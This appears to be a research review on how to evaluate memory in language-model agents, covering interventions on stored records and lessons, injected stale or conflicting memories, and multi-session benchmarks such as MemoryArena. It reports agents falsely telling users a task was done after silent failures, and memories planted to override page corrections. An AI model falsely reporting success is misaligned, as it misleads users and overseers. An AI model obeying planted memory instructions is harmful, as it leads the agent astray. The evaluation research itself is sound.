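| Shuffled | Raw records | The same steps in random order | "Answer is CORRECT" appears before the first search |
| Irrelevant | Both forms | A record or statement unrelated to the task | "Literature contains various genres and styles." |
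| Corrupted | Condensed lessons | The lesson with some words replaced by error codes | A code replaces "or" in "conflicting or ambiguous search results" |
| Filler | Condensed lessons | Meaningless symbols | Rows of dollar signs and asterisks |

A separate condition removed the whole section, including the heading. Comparing it with the empty version, which kept the heading, shows whether the heading alone has an effect.

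They consider an agent faithful to its experience if altering that experience significantly changes its behaviour. In most of the tests, they measured behaviour by success rate or accuracy.

### Records matter more than lessons

The contrast between records and lessons was large on ALFWorld. The table shows results for G-Memory with Qwen3-235B-A22B. "Reference" records come from a collection prepared in advance, and "execution" records come from the agents' own work during the test.

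| What the researchers changed | Success rate | Tasks completed, out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 105 |
| Execution records emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Reference records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% | 104 |

The loss of 41 tasks with irrelevant reference records is far too large to be chance. The loss of nine with empty execution records is less certain. If chance variation is as large as in the coding studies by Xu and colleagues and Renor, the difference between two runs with the same setup has a standard deviation of three to five tasks. The two results also don't show that reference records matter more than execution records, because the researchers replaced the reference records with irrelevant ones but emptied the execution records.

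ExpeL showed a similar pattern with GPT-4o. On most of its benchmarks, which included all 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 WebShop requests, the agent did much worse when the records of its past successes were missing or irrelevant. Altering or removing the lessons usually made little difference. Results were much the same with Qwen3-235B-A22B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones completed more tasks but were still much more sensitive to changes in the records than in the lessons. The backbone model writes ExpeL's lessons, so better writing by the larger models apparently didn't close the gap.

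One possible explanation is that an agent with both records and lessons relies mainly on the records. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, so it can be used to test this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of WebArena tasks. Yet when the researchers corrupted the lessons, made them irrelevant or replaced them with symbols, the success rate barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. Tests with two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar results.

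This is puzzling because symbols contain no advice, so the agent should have done as badly with them as with no lessons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. For example, a heading that introduces past experience might prompt the model to plan more carefully. Researchers could test this by giving the no-memory agent the same heading and instructions and measuring whether it reasons more before each action.

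### Three proposed causes

The researchers propose that many lessons are too vague or poorly matched to the task, that models rely more on the current episode than on retrieved advice, and that some tasks don't require experience.

The evidence about the quality of lessons comes from the web tasks that an agent failed only when it had lessons. In one, a customer wanted to know the refund on a cancelled order, including shipping. One lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it and reported $2,126.32, the total of a different order. Without lessons, it opened the right order and found the correct amount, $365.42. In another task, the agent typed "Anker chargers" into a search box but didn't submit the search. It then followed a lesson about incomplete search results and told the customer there were no such chargers.

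The researchers sorted these failures into distraction from the goal, overreliance on incorrect assumptions, and premature conclusions. Distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of the failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the website, but 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same lesson may therefore need different wording for different models.

The refund case also complicates the main finding, because the agent mentioned the lesson in its reasoning and followed it, which suggests that it didn't ignore the content. Lessons that cause about as many failures as they prevent would leave the average unchanged, so an evaluator should also count the individual tasks whose outcomes change.

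To study how models process the prompt, the researchers used Integrated Gradients, a method for estimating how much each part of a prompt influences the output. They used a cheaper approximation, which scores a section *T* of the prompt as

$$\text{influence}(T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the vector that represents token *i*, and *L* is the model's prediction error on the output. A token scores highly if a small change to its vector would change the error a lot. On ALFWorld with Qwen3 models, lessons scored low throughout the network, past records scored moderately, and the current episode dominated the later layers.

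This agrees with the intervention results, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers calculated the scores only for the agent's final action. A lesson about where to look for a mug might be decisive early in the episode but no longer matter when the agent puts the mug on a shelf. The score for the lesson section also rose in the early layers when the section contained only a heading, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model found useful content.

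The researchers recommend supplying experience when the agent needs it instead of always putting it at the start. Their follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), supports this approach with results from an agent that can call on its experience while it reasons about the next action. MemCompiler's large gain on ALFWorld also suggests that how an agent receives advice can matter a great deal.

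The claim that some tasks don't need experience is based on two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts. With ExpeL and Qwen3-32B, the agent answered 62% of one set correctly without intervention and between 63% and 65% after each of the seven interventions. On the other set, it scored 48% without intervention and between 43% and 47% after the interventions. The researchers conclude that the model relied on knowledge from its training. But they altered the records and lessons separately, so the agent could have used whichever was still intact.

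### What an unchanged score means

If altering a lesson doesn't change the score, the agent may have ignored the lesson. There are several other possible explanations, and the study's interventions don't fully distinguish between them.

The corrupted lesson may still be readable. In the printed example, the agent can still tell that it should look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. An agent that understands and follows this advice is making good use of its memory. A better test would replace the advice with a different instruction that is equally clear.

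The agent may also recognise damaged text and disregard it, which is the right response to obviously useless text such as symbols or remarks about literature. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that periodically rewrites its text memory. Altering details at a rate of 40% reduced the agent's recall from 76% to 60%. With random text at the same rate, recall stayed at 76%, although both kinds of damage affected a similar share of the conversation turns that contained answers. An evaluator who tested only random text might have concluded that the content of the memory didn't matter.

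Another possibility is that the agent can get the same information elsewhere. A record of a successful chore shows the agent how to wash a mug, so a lesson about washing mugs adds little. *ExpeL* reports success rates on ALFWorld of 50% with lessons alone, 55% with records alone and 59% with both. Adding lessons to the records gained four points, or about five tasks. Unless damaged lessons mislead the agent, damaging them could lower the success rate by no more than that, even if the agent normally follows them closely. On WebShop, the results were 37% with lessons alone and 38% with records alone, so the records were hardly more useful than the lessons there.

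To test for this overlap, an evaluator can remove the records and lessons separately and then together. Suppose the results are:

| | Lessons present | Lessons removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Records present** | 80% | 78% |
| **Records removed** | 75% | 55% |

Removing the lessons lowers the score by two points and removing the records lowers it by five, but removing both lowers it by 25. The other 18 points come from help that either the lessons or the records can provide. Someone who had run only the test in the top row would have concluded that the lessons were nearly worthless.

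Finally, the test may be too small to detect a modest benefit. With 134 tasks, a single comparison has a margin of error of about five to seven points if results vary by chance as much as in the coding studies. Real lessons and symbols differed by only one task in the G-Memory test, but lessons could still improve the score by several points. The same pattern across many models and benchmarks makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

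ReasoningBank's results are harder to dismiss because its agent had no past records to use instead, and removing the lessons lowered its success rate. If the agent had recognised the symbols as useless, it should have done about as badly as it did with no lessons, but it did better. Unless chance or the repeated updating of the store explains the difference, some of the benefit came from something other than the lessons' advice.

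### What a changed score means

If an agent scores lower after its memory is changed, that is evidence that the memory affected the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the memory or reasoned well from it.

An agent that copies old commands without thinking is highly faithful by the study's definition, because it is very sensitive to its records. If the recorded steps are in the wrong order, it will follow that order and fail. To tell copying from reasoning, an evaluator can use tasks in which only part of the record applies. For example, if the record describes washing a mug and putting it on a shelf, the new task could be to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. An agent that understands the record should keep the washing step and change the destination.

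The replacement text can also mislead the agent. In the study's example of an irrelevant record, the question is about the birthplace of a singer's father, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". Because this record shows a bad way to answer questions, a lower score could mean either that the agent needed its original record or that the new one misled it. A replacement should be a sound record from the same environment. In ALFWorld, it could describe a different chore with correctly worded commands. The agent would then still have examples of the command syntax, so losing the syntax couldn't be mistaken for losing relevant advice.

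An agent's behaviour can also change without affecting its success rate. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced part of an agent's summary of its current situation with made-up information in the same format and position. The agent performed between 3 and 23 extra retrieval actions in each of the 20 runs, but the number of actions that carried out the task didn't change. An evaluator should therefore record what the agent does at each step as well as whether it succeeds.

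A complementary test keeps the memory the same and changes the question. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) paired memories from LongMemEval-V2 with questions they help to answer and with similar questions they don't. The memory improved the result in 36.0% of the first group and 6.8% of the second. The difference remained when the researchers moved the memory within the prompt and when they used a different model to answer. This is good evidence that the benefit came mainly from relevant content, because each memory added the same text and formatting to both kinds of question.

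### A procedure for all four families

An evaluator can run the same basic test on household, science, shopping and dialogue tasks:

1. Fill the memory store and freeze it. Alter the retrieved text after the search, so that the changes don't affect which items the system finds.
2. Run the unaltered agent at least twice on every task to measure how often outcomes change by chance.
3. Run it with the whole memory section removed, then with only the heading and instructions.
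4. Replace the memory with sound but unrelated material of the same length and format.
5. Replace one detail with an equally reasonable alternative and check whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.
6. If the agent has several sources of the same information, alter them separately and together.

Suppose an agent scores 60% with the memory section removed, 64% with only its heading, 63% with unrelated text of the same length and 75% with its real memory. Most of the 15-point gain depends on content, since the agent scores 12 points higher with its real memory than with the unrelated text. If it scored 74% with the unrelated text, the evaluator would have little evidence that it used what it remembered.

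Some memory systems also use extra computation, and none of these replacements controls for that. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) includes a baseline that has no persistent memory but generates five candidates for the current task. This shows how much of an improvement could come from giving the model more attempts at each decision.

Other systems run their own tests on memories. *ConMem* (2026) compares the agent's responses with and without a memory on several invented scenarios to determine whether to keep it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that also tries a perturbed version of each memory before the agent answers. An evaluator testing such a system should alter a memory after this selection step, because the system may otherwise remove the altered memory before it reaches the agent.

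The swap in step 5 is the most direct test of whether the agent uses the content of its memory, as long as neither version gives the agent a reason to reject it. The table lists suggested swaps for each family.

| Family | Version A | Version B | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Past searches for a mug start with the cabinets | They start with the shelves | The first place the agent searches |
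| ScienceWorld | Past experiments heat substances on the stove | They use another working source of heat | The source the agent chooses |
| WebShop | The lesson is to search by product type and material | The lesson is to search by product type and colour | The agent's first query |
| LoCoMo | Melanie's dog has the name Luna | The dog has the name Nora | The name in the answer |

For the first three families, the evaluator should choose alternatives that the no-memory agent picks about equally often. Otherwise a strong habit could hide the effect of the memory. If *a* is the behaviour that version A recommends, then

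$$\text{content effect} = \Pr(a \mid A) - \Pr(a \mid B)$$

For example, if an agent starts with the cabinets in 70% of episodes with version A and 30% with version B, the content effect is 40 percentage points. The agent may complete the same number of tasks with either version, since either starting place is reasonable. In ScienceWorld, where partial credit favours the standard solution, the comparison should use the agent's choice of heat source rather than its score.

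### Removing the evidence for a dialogue answer

An evaluator can also use the evidence labels in LoCoMo and LongMemEval to remove the passage that contains the answer. But the same fact may remain in a summary, an extracted note or a link between two records. The safest method is to delete the passage from the original conversation, check for other mentions of the fact, and rebuild the memory store.

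Rebuilding the store can itself change the answers, especially if a language model writes the memories. The evaluator therefore needs a second version without an unrelated passage of similar length. To save time, both versions can omit passages for several questions at once, as long as no omitted passage is needed for another question in the test.

Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the full conversation, 79 without the unrelated passages and 25 without the supporting ones. About 54 correct answers depend on the supporting passages. The other 25 need closer inspection. Some facts may be easy to guess or may follow from other parts of the conversation. The model may have seen LoCoMo, whose conversations have been public since 2024, during training, or the LLM judge may have accepted a vague answer. The evaluator should also count how often the agent admits that it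 doesn't know, which is the right response when the supporting passages are missing.

*Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) takes questions that the agent gets wrong even with the full conversation and tests whether it fails to find the evidence or fails to use it. The model receives only the supporting messages, those messages plus enough others to make ten, or the top ten messages from an ordinary search. A lower score with the added messages than with the supporting messages alone shows that irrelevant messages distract the model. A further drop with the search results shows that the search is missing evidence. If the model answers wrongly with only the supporting messages and the answer key is correct, it failed to use a fact in its prompt, which also happened often in the *When Does Memory Help?* pilot.

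## Testing what happens when a memory is wrong

Swapping one memory for an equally reasonable one shows whether an agent uses what it stored, but not what it does when a memory is wrong. The standard benchmarks rarely test the latter, because little changes between episodes. A command that cleans a mug in ALFWorld's training tasks also cleans one in its test tasks, ScienceWorld's building keeps its layout, and WebShop's prices never change. Many evaluators also store only successful attempts, most of which stay valid.

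Some tasks include exceptions, such as ScienceWorld's broken stoves, but the benchmarks don't score separately how an agent deals with them. LoCoMo doesn't test updated facts, and LongMemEval tests them only where the new information openly contradicts the old. An agent that treated every memory as correct could still do well on all of these tests.

### Four kinds of wrong memory

| Kind | Household example | Shopping example | What the agent should do |
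|---|---|---|---|
| Stale: true once, but no longer | The mug was in cabinet 3, but someone has moved it | The user wore a size 38 and now wears a 39 | Check, then use the current information |
| Contradictory: two memories disagree | One record puts the mug on the desk, another in the sink | One note gives the user's preferred shoe colour as black, another as red | Find out which is right, or ask |
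| Irrelevant: true, but no use here | A record of heating a potato, when the task is to look at a vase under a lamp | The user's favourite coffee, when the task is to buy shoes | Ignore it |
| Misapplied: sound, but for a different case | A record of putting a mug straight on a shelf, when the new task needs a clean one | "Buy the cheapest", which the user wanted for batteries, applied to a wedding present | Use only the part that fits |

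A memory can also be false from the start, like the lamp rule in the WikiTrace study.

Evaluators should test each kind of wrong memory separately. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) moved key requirements of four office tasks into an agent's memory and then added bad entries. The average score was 67.3 with clean memory, 44.0 with irrelevant entries added, 37.3 with contradictory ones and 33.8 with plausible false ones. Four tasks and one model are too few to rank the three kinds by harm, but even irrelevant entries lowered the score. *RPMS* (2026) addresses misapplied memories with a filter that removes those inconsistent with the current state of the room. Turning it off lowered a small model's score on ALFWorld by 3.7 to 6.0 percentage points, or five to eight tasks.

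Stale memories are hardest to spot when nobody announces the change. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The two statements don't contradict each other, but the assistant should stop suggesting the bicycle. The benchmark has 400 such cases with three questions each. One asks whether the old fact still holds, one wrongly assumes that it does, and one is an ordinary request that depends on the change. The best model tested got 55.2% right. Some cases are debatable, though. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that they have moved, although they might only be travelling.

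### Tools that change after the agent has learned them

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed software tools after agents had learned to use them. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar expects a meeting's participants in a field named "attendees", and the other in "guests".

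The agent first completes a task on one version. It then gets a similar task, either on the same version, where its experience is still valid, or on the other, where it is outdated. For comparison, some agents do only the second task. The tools don't report the change. For example, a calendar that expects "guests" accepts a request with "attendees", returns the usual confirmation and saves a meeting with no participants. A program then checks what the tool actually saved.

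In one condition, the documentation left out what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Across six models, agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. The agents had no sign of the change before they acted, so it was reasonable to start with the old usage, but they failed to check the result.

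In another condition, the agent's tool definition listed the new field or value. Agents without experience almost always succeeded, but agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

Agents that read the saved entry back usually caught the mistake. In 350 runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, agents used the old form in 281. They read the entry back in 97 of those runs and succeeded in 94. In the other 184, they didn't read it back and succeeded in only one. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back every entry and was hardly affected by the changes.

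The researchers also compared four places to keep the experience: the earlier conversation, a memory file the agent writes, the three entries from that file that best match the request, and a skill (a reusable script with a note). The final request in this test referred to something from the earlier task, such as "my review panel", so agents needed the memory to succeed.

| Form of memory | No experience | Valid | Outdated |
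|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 7% | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved entries | 10% | 96% | 76% |
| Skill | 3% | 91% | 61% |

Outdated experience did the least damage when the agent had only notes. Those agents also looked at the documentation more often, though the researchers didn't test whether that was the reason. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

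Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised the 46% only to 50%. Telling it to read the documentation first raised the figure to 99% when the instruction came at the end of the request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. Telling it to check the saved result raised the figure to 91%, but the agent then made more than twice as many model calls as an agent with valid experience needed.

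### Old successes in ALFWorld

ALFWorld at least returns "Nothing happens" when a command fails, but this may not keep an outdated record from misleading an agent. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful attempts at similar chores. The records used an older command format, so some of their commands no longer suited the game. The table gives success rates on the 134 unseen tasks.

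| What the agent received | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Ten full records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| The same records, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Ten full records with updated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |

Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines, but the smaller model went from losing 52 points to gaining 10. The length of the records explains little of that model's loss. The larger model recovered 11 points when the records were shorter, perhaps because it then saw fewer of the old commands. A third model, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 78.4% to 59.7% with the old records.

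The researchers also tried records that matched the current setup, which raised the 14B model's success rate to 79.9% on ALFWorld and from 25.5% to 38.3% on ScienceWorld, so past successes weren't harmful in themselves. A similar mismatch could also explain some large losses in other studies, such as the smallest model's loss with A-Mem in MemCompiler. Before blaming a memory system for such a loss, an evaluator should replay some of the stored commands to check that they still work.

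### Memories that conflict with the page

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested what web agents do when a memory conflicts with the task or the current page. For each task, they prepared a helpful memory and a conflicting one of the same length and layout. The conflicting memory mentioned real buttons and links, so an agent that followed it would take plausible but wrong actions. As a control, they used a memory from a different task on the same site.

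On 77 WebArena tasks, five models followed the conflicting memory at the first step in 63% to 72% of runs. When a memory led two Qwen models off the path they took without it, they returned to that path in only 7% to 15% of runs with conflicting memories and 27% to 42% with helpful ones.

The researchers had picked the 77 tasks because memory had changed their outcome in earlier runs. Choosing tasks this way tends to exaggerate the effect, so they built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 web tasks that each contain a plausible wrong path. The table shows success rates with the memory visible at every step.

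| Model | No memory | Helpful | Conflicting | From another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 36.3% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 53.2% | 1.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | 62.3% | 6.9% | 31.2% |

Every model lost between 79% and 94% of its successes. The researchers conclude that stronger agents suffer more damage, but those agents' success rates fell by more percentage points mainly because they started higher.

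In one group of tasks, the page explicitly corrects the agent, but the memory contains an instruction to ignore the correction. Without memory, Gemini-3-Flash completed 23.2% of these tasks and Qwen3.5-27B completed 25.0%, but neither completed any with the conflicting memory.

A warning to verify before acting made Qwen3.5-27B more careful with every memory, good or bad. It reduced the loss from conflicting memories by 17.2 points and the gain from helpful ones by 11.0. If *w* is the share of tasks with a conflicting memory and the rest have a helpful one, the warning pays off only when

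$$17.2\,w > 11.0\,(1-w)$$

or when *w* is above 39%. An evaluator who tested only wrong memories would recommend the warning even for a store that is 95% correct.

### Locating the error with HaluMem

In an example from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a user named Barbara mentions her promotion to Senior Researcher. When someone later asks for her job title, the system answers "Lead Research Scientist". It may never have stored the promotion, it may have failed to replace the old title, or it may have had the right title and still answered wrongly. An ordinary dialogue benchmark scores only the last step of this chain:

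$$\hat{y} = A\big(R(U(E(D)),\,q),\,q\big)$$

Here *E* extracts memories from the dialogue *D*, *U* updates the store, *R* retrieves what seems relevant to the question *q*, and *A* writes the answer. A mistake in any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer, so a developer can't tell from the final score which step to fix.

HaluMem therefore adds answer keys for the earlier steps. For 20 simulated users, it lists the facts a memory system should store after each session and the old facts the system should replace. An LLM judge compares the system's store with these lists as the conversation goes on, then marks its answers to 3,467 questions. The dialogues also contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user doesn't confirm it. The system should not store these false claims. The table shows results for the shorter version of HaluMem.

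| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Zep | not measurable | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% |

Mem0, Supermemory and Zep scored within three points of each other on the questions, but Zep made almost three times as many correct updates as Supermemory. Many updates were missed because the system had never extracted and stored the original fact. MemOS stored the most facts but also accepted more than half of the false ones, while Memobase rejected 81% of them. MemOS comes from MemTensor, where several of the researchers work, so an independent rerun would be useful.

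HaluMem checks for an update in the ten memories that the system's own search returns, so a correct update can count as missing if the search doesn't find it. The benchmark doesn't score retrieval separately. Good storage also doesn't guarantee the best answers. In *MemReader* (2026), a newer system stored 96.6% of the facts and made 94.6% of the updates correctly, but MemOS answered more questions correctly.

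### Injecting errors at a known rate

An evaluator can turn any of the four standard benchmarks into a test of wrong memories:

1. Fill the store, check that its contents are correct and freeze it. Run the agent with this store and with no memory.
2. Choose one kind of error and write wrong versions of some memories, with the same length and format. They must be plausible, since agents may simply disregard text that is visibly damaged.
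3. Replace a fixed share of the store, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and keep a list of the changes. Repeat with several random selections.
4. In another run, delete those memories instead of replacing them.
5. For each episode, record whether the agent retrieved a wrong memory, checked it before acting, acted on it, recovered and reported the outcome truthfully.
6. Record how often the agent checks correct memories too, because needless checks use up steps.

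*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) creates stale memories by undoing updates. If a user has switched from economy to business class flights, for example, its injector restores the old preference and deletes the new one.

Step 4 separates the harm caused by false information from the harm caused by losing true information. *StateWise* (2026) compared what happened when a single record was correct, corrupted or deleted. Deleting the corrupted record reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed for the task.

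Wrong memories can affect a much larger share of episodes than their share of the store. If 20% of the memories are wrong and the agent retrieves five at random, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. If it retrieves ten, the chance is 89%. Two systems with equally corrupted stores may therefore face very different tests if they retrieve different numbers of memories, so the evaluator should report both the share of memories that are wrong and the share of episodes they affect.

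The evaluator also has to define in advance what counts as a check. In ALFWorld, the agent could look at what it is carrying before following a record that assumes it has the mug. In ScienceWorld, it could read the thermometer, and in WebShop, it could open the product page to confirm the price. A dialogue agent could search the original conversation. The step limit has to leave room for these checks. Xu, Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents allowed two checks rarely looked up the source of an inherited rule, while those allowed four did so 88.7% of the time.

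*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) replaced 20% of an agent's stored experience with plausible but wrong rules, which lowered its partial-credit score on EB-ALFRED from 63.0 to 46.7. With the wrong rules, the agent did worse than a plain ReAct agent, which scored 55.3. The paper reports exactly the same drop for an unrelated test in which objects had new names. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

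The time an agent takes to notice an error also matters. *LongBusBench* (2026) has agents control buses and uses forged records to make a bad plan look like the best one. One memory system stopped relying on the forged records in 43 of 48 runs, but typically only about two hours into the simulated episode. A final score would combine the bad start with the recovery.

### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

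Memory errors that arise during use tend to come from the step in which the model writes the memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models merged lessons from unrelated tasks, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew overly narrow rules from similar examples. On WebShop, an agent succeeded in 64% of 50 test episodes with workflows distilled from eight examples, but in 20% with workflows from 128 examples, the same as without memory. One bad workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying, and removing that workflow raised the success rate.

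A faulty workflow like this can affect every task of its type. Random errors usually leave some correct memories alongside the wrong ones, so the agent may notice a contradiction. Injecting errors at random may therefore understate the harm from a systematic mistake. An evaluator can also corrupt every memory about one procedure, such as using a lamp, and compare the result with what happens when the same number of errors are scattered at random.

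Handwritten histories can also hide the problem. When Xu, Yin and colleagues replaced the agent's own outdated experience with a tidy handwritten example that included a check of the saved result, success rose from 46% to 88%. The agents had copied the check along with the outdated command. When the example omitted the check, they succeeded 58% of the time.

Artificial errors can also exaggerate the harm. The memories in MemTrapBench were designed to mislead agents. When Chen, Bai and Yuille used memories generated from ordinary runs on 684 WebArena tasks, the success rates of two models changed by only −1.9 and +1.7 points. Those memories included good and bad ones, so the small average changes could hide harm on individual tasks.

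In ALFWorld, an inserted statement about an object may also become true or false as the agent moves things. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) avoids this by repeating real observations from the same episode, each labeled with its step. This method can add irrelevant information, but it can't produce a false lesson.

The most realistic way to test stale memories is to let the agent gather its own experience and then change the environment. In ALFWorld, for example, an evaluator could rename "put" to "move" after the training tasks and list the new command in the prompt. To test false and misapplied lessons, the evaluator can collect real mistakes from the system's own memory store, label them by hand and inject them at a chosen rate.

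## Building tasks that cannot be solved without memory

An evaluator can also change the tasks themselves, so that an agent with an empty memory store cannot succeed. Suppose a customer and a support agent agree in March on a partial refund of $37.50, which the shop will pay once the goods come back. In April the customer writes that the parcel has arrived and asks for the agreed refund. The order record shows the full price but not the agreed amount. An agent that remembers the March conversation can finish the task with one command, while an agent without that memory has to ask or guess.

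A task requires memory only if the agent needs a fact from earlier to succeed and can't get it from the new message, the tools or the model's training. It also helps if the rest of the task is easy, because a failure is then more likely to come from memory. Most tasks in the standard benchmarks don't meet these conditions, and running them one after another doesn't help, because the agent can still solve each one without remembering the others.

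The later task can depend on a skill instead of a fact, but this is harder to arrange because a strong model may work out the skill from scratch.

### Six linked purchases

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks that each span several sessions. In its 150 shopping tasks, which use products from WebShop, a simulated shop, the agent buys six products in six sessions. The memory store starts empty, and the software adds a record of each session when it ends. The next session's prompt contains the new instruction and whatever the memory system retrieves.

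In one example, the agent has bought a television and a compact soundbar and now needs a wall mount. The instruction pairs compact soundbars with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones, and gives other rules for other kinds of soundbar, but it doesn't mention which kind the agent bought. An agent with the full history chose an articulating mount. An agent that used keyword search retrieved the rules but not the purchase, and bought a low-profile mount.

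Each session offers five products, three of which are compatible with the earlier purchases. The instruction also states a preference, such as the highest rating or the lowest price, so only one of the three is correct.

### Progress without success

MemoryArena's success rate for shopping is the share of tasks in which the agent gets all six purchases right. Its progress score also gives credit for unfinished tasks. If task *i* has *n*<sub>i</sub> subtasks and the agent completes *c*<sub>i</sub> of them, then over *N* tasks

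$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

An agent that gets three of the six purchases right in every task has a progress score of 0.5 and a success rate of zero. The table shows the shopping results with GPT-5-mini as the backbone model (listed as GPT-5.1-mini in the paper's tables).

| What the agent had | Success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 0.01 | 0.58 |
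| Keyword search (BM25) | 0 | 0.56 |
| Similarity search | 0 | 0.55 |
| MemoRAG | 0 | 0.54 |
| GraphRAG | 0 | 0.52 |
| Letta | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0 | 0.43 |
| Mirix | 0 | 0.41 |
| ReasoningBank | 0 | 0.27 |

Success rates don't distinguish the systems, because every memory and retrieval system scored zero and the full-context baseline completed only one or two of 150 tasks. Progress scores varied more. Keyword search was only two points behind the full-context baseline, while ReasoningBank was 31 points behind. The paper also reports an average progress of 0.64 for agents with the full history, but that average includes stronger models, so comparing it with the memory systems would exaggerate the advantage of the full history.

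The success rates are near zero partly because each task requires six correct purchases in a row. An agent with an independent 56% chance of getting each purchase right would complete only 0.56<sup>6</sup>, or 3%, of tasks.

He and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone model. It succeeded on 13% of the shopping tasks with the full history, 4% with similarity search and none with Letta. A stronger model therefore raises the scores from near zero, but not by much.

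### How much the shopping tasks depend on memory

The main comparison has no agent without memory, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from remembering earlier purchases. Some of it may not have needed memory. The correct product is the best of the three compatible ones. If price and rating are unrelated to compatibility, the best of all five products is compatible three times out of five, and is then the correct answer. An agent that ignored its earlier purchases and always bought the highest-rated or cheapest product, whichever the task asked for, would get the first purchase right and about 60% of the others. Its progress score would be 0.67, and it would complete about 8% of the tasks.

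This rule would beat every GPT-5-mini agent in the table. The real figure may differ, since price can depend on compatibility (for example, a stand for a larger television may cost more). An evaluator could make the rule fail on every purchase after the first by ensuring that the best product by the stated preference is always incompatible.

The tasks also have difficulties that better memory can't solve. In one session, the agent had to buy the cheapest suitable moisturiser. GPT-5-mini bought the first plausible one, at $19.99, without looking at the others, one of which cost $13.45. Because the answer key is fixed, an agent can also lose marks later for an early mistake. If it buys the wrong soundbar and then correctly matches a mount to it, it may lose marks for both.

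To test how much a better memory could help, the researchers gave the full-context agent the correct outcomes of all earlier subtasks and short descriptions of how to do them. Its success rate on shopping rose by only 1.6 percentage points, from about 1%, so nearly all the failures remained even when the agent had almost everything a memory system could provide. On the mathematics tasks, the same information raised the success rate by 16 percentage points.

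### Two later comparisons

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, reran the benchmark with GPT-5-mini to test MemoryLake, their own company's memory system. Of the four agents tested on all 150 shopping tasks, only the one with the full history completed any, and it completed one. The share of correct purchases was 30.0% with the full history, 29.7% with similarity search, 29.6% with MemoryLake and 24.3% with Mem0. For the full history, He and colleagues reported progress of 58%, almost twice as high. The two studies may have configured the agent or counted correct purchases differently, so comparing a new system's result with a published one is unsafe.

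MemoryLake still had the highest average score across the benchmark's five kinds of task, at 20.5%, compared with 13.6% for the full-context agent. That average gives the 20 physics problems as much weight as the 150 shopping tasks, so solving one physics problem adds one percentage point to it. MemoryLake solved 12 of the physics problems and the full-context agent solved nine.

*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent without memory that the earlier comparison lacked. It tests three memory systems on 40 of the shopping tasks, with three runs for each of three models.

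| Progress | No memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.178 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.204 |
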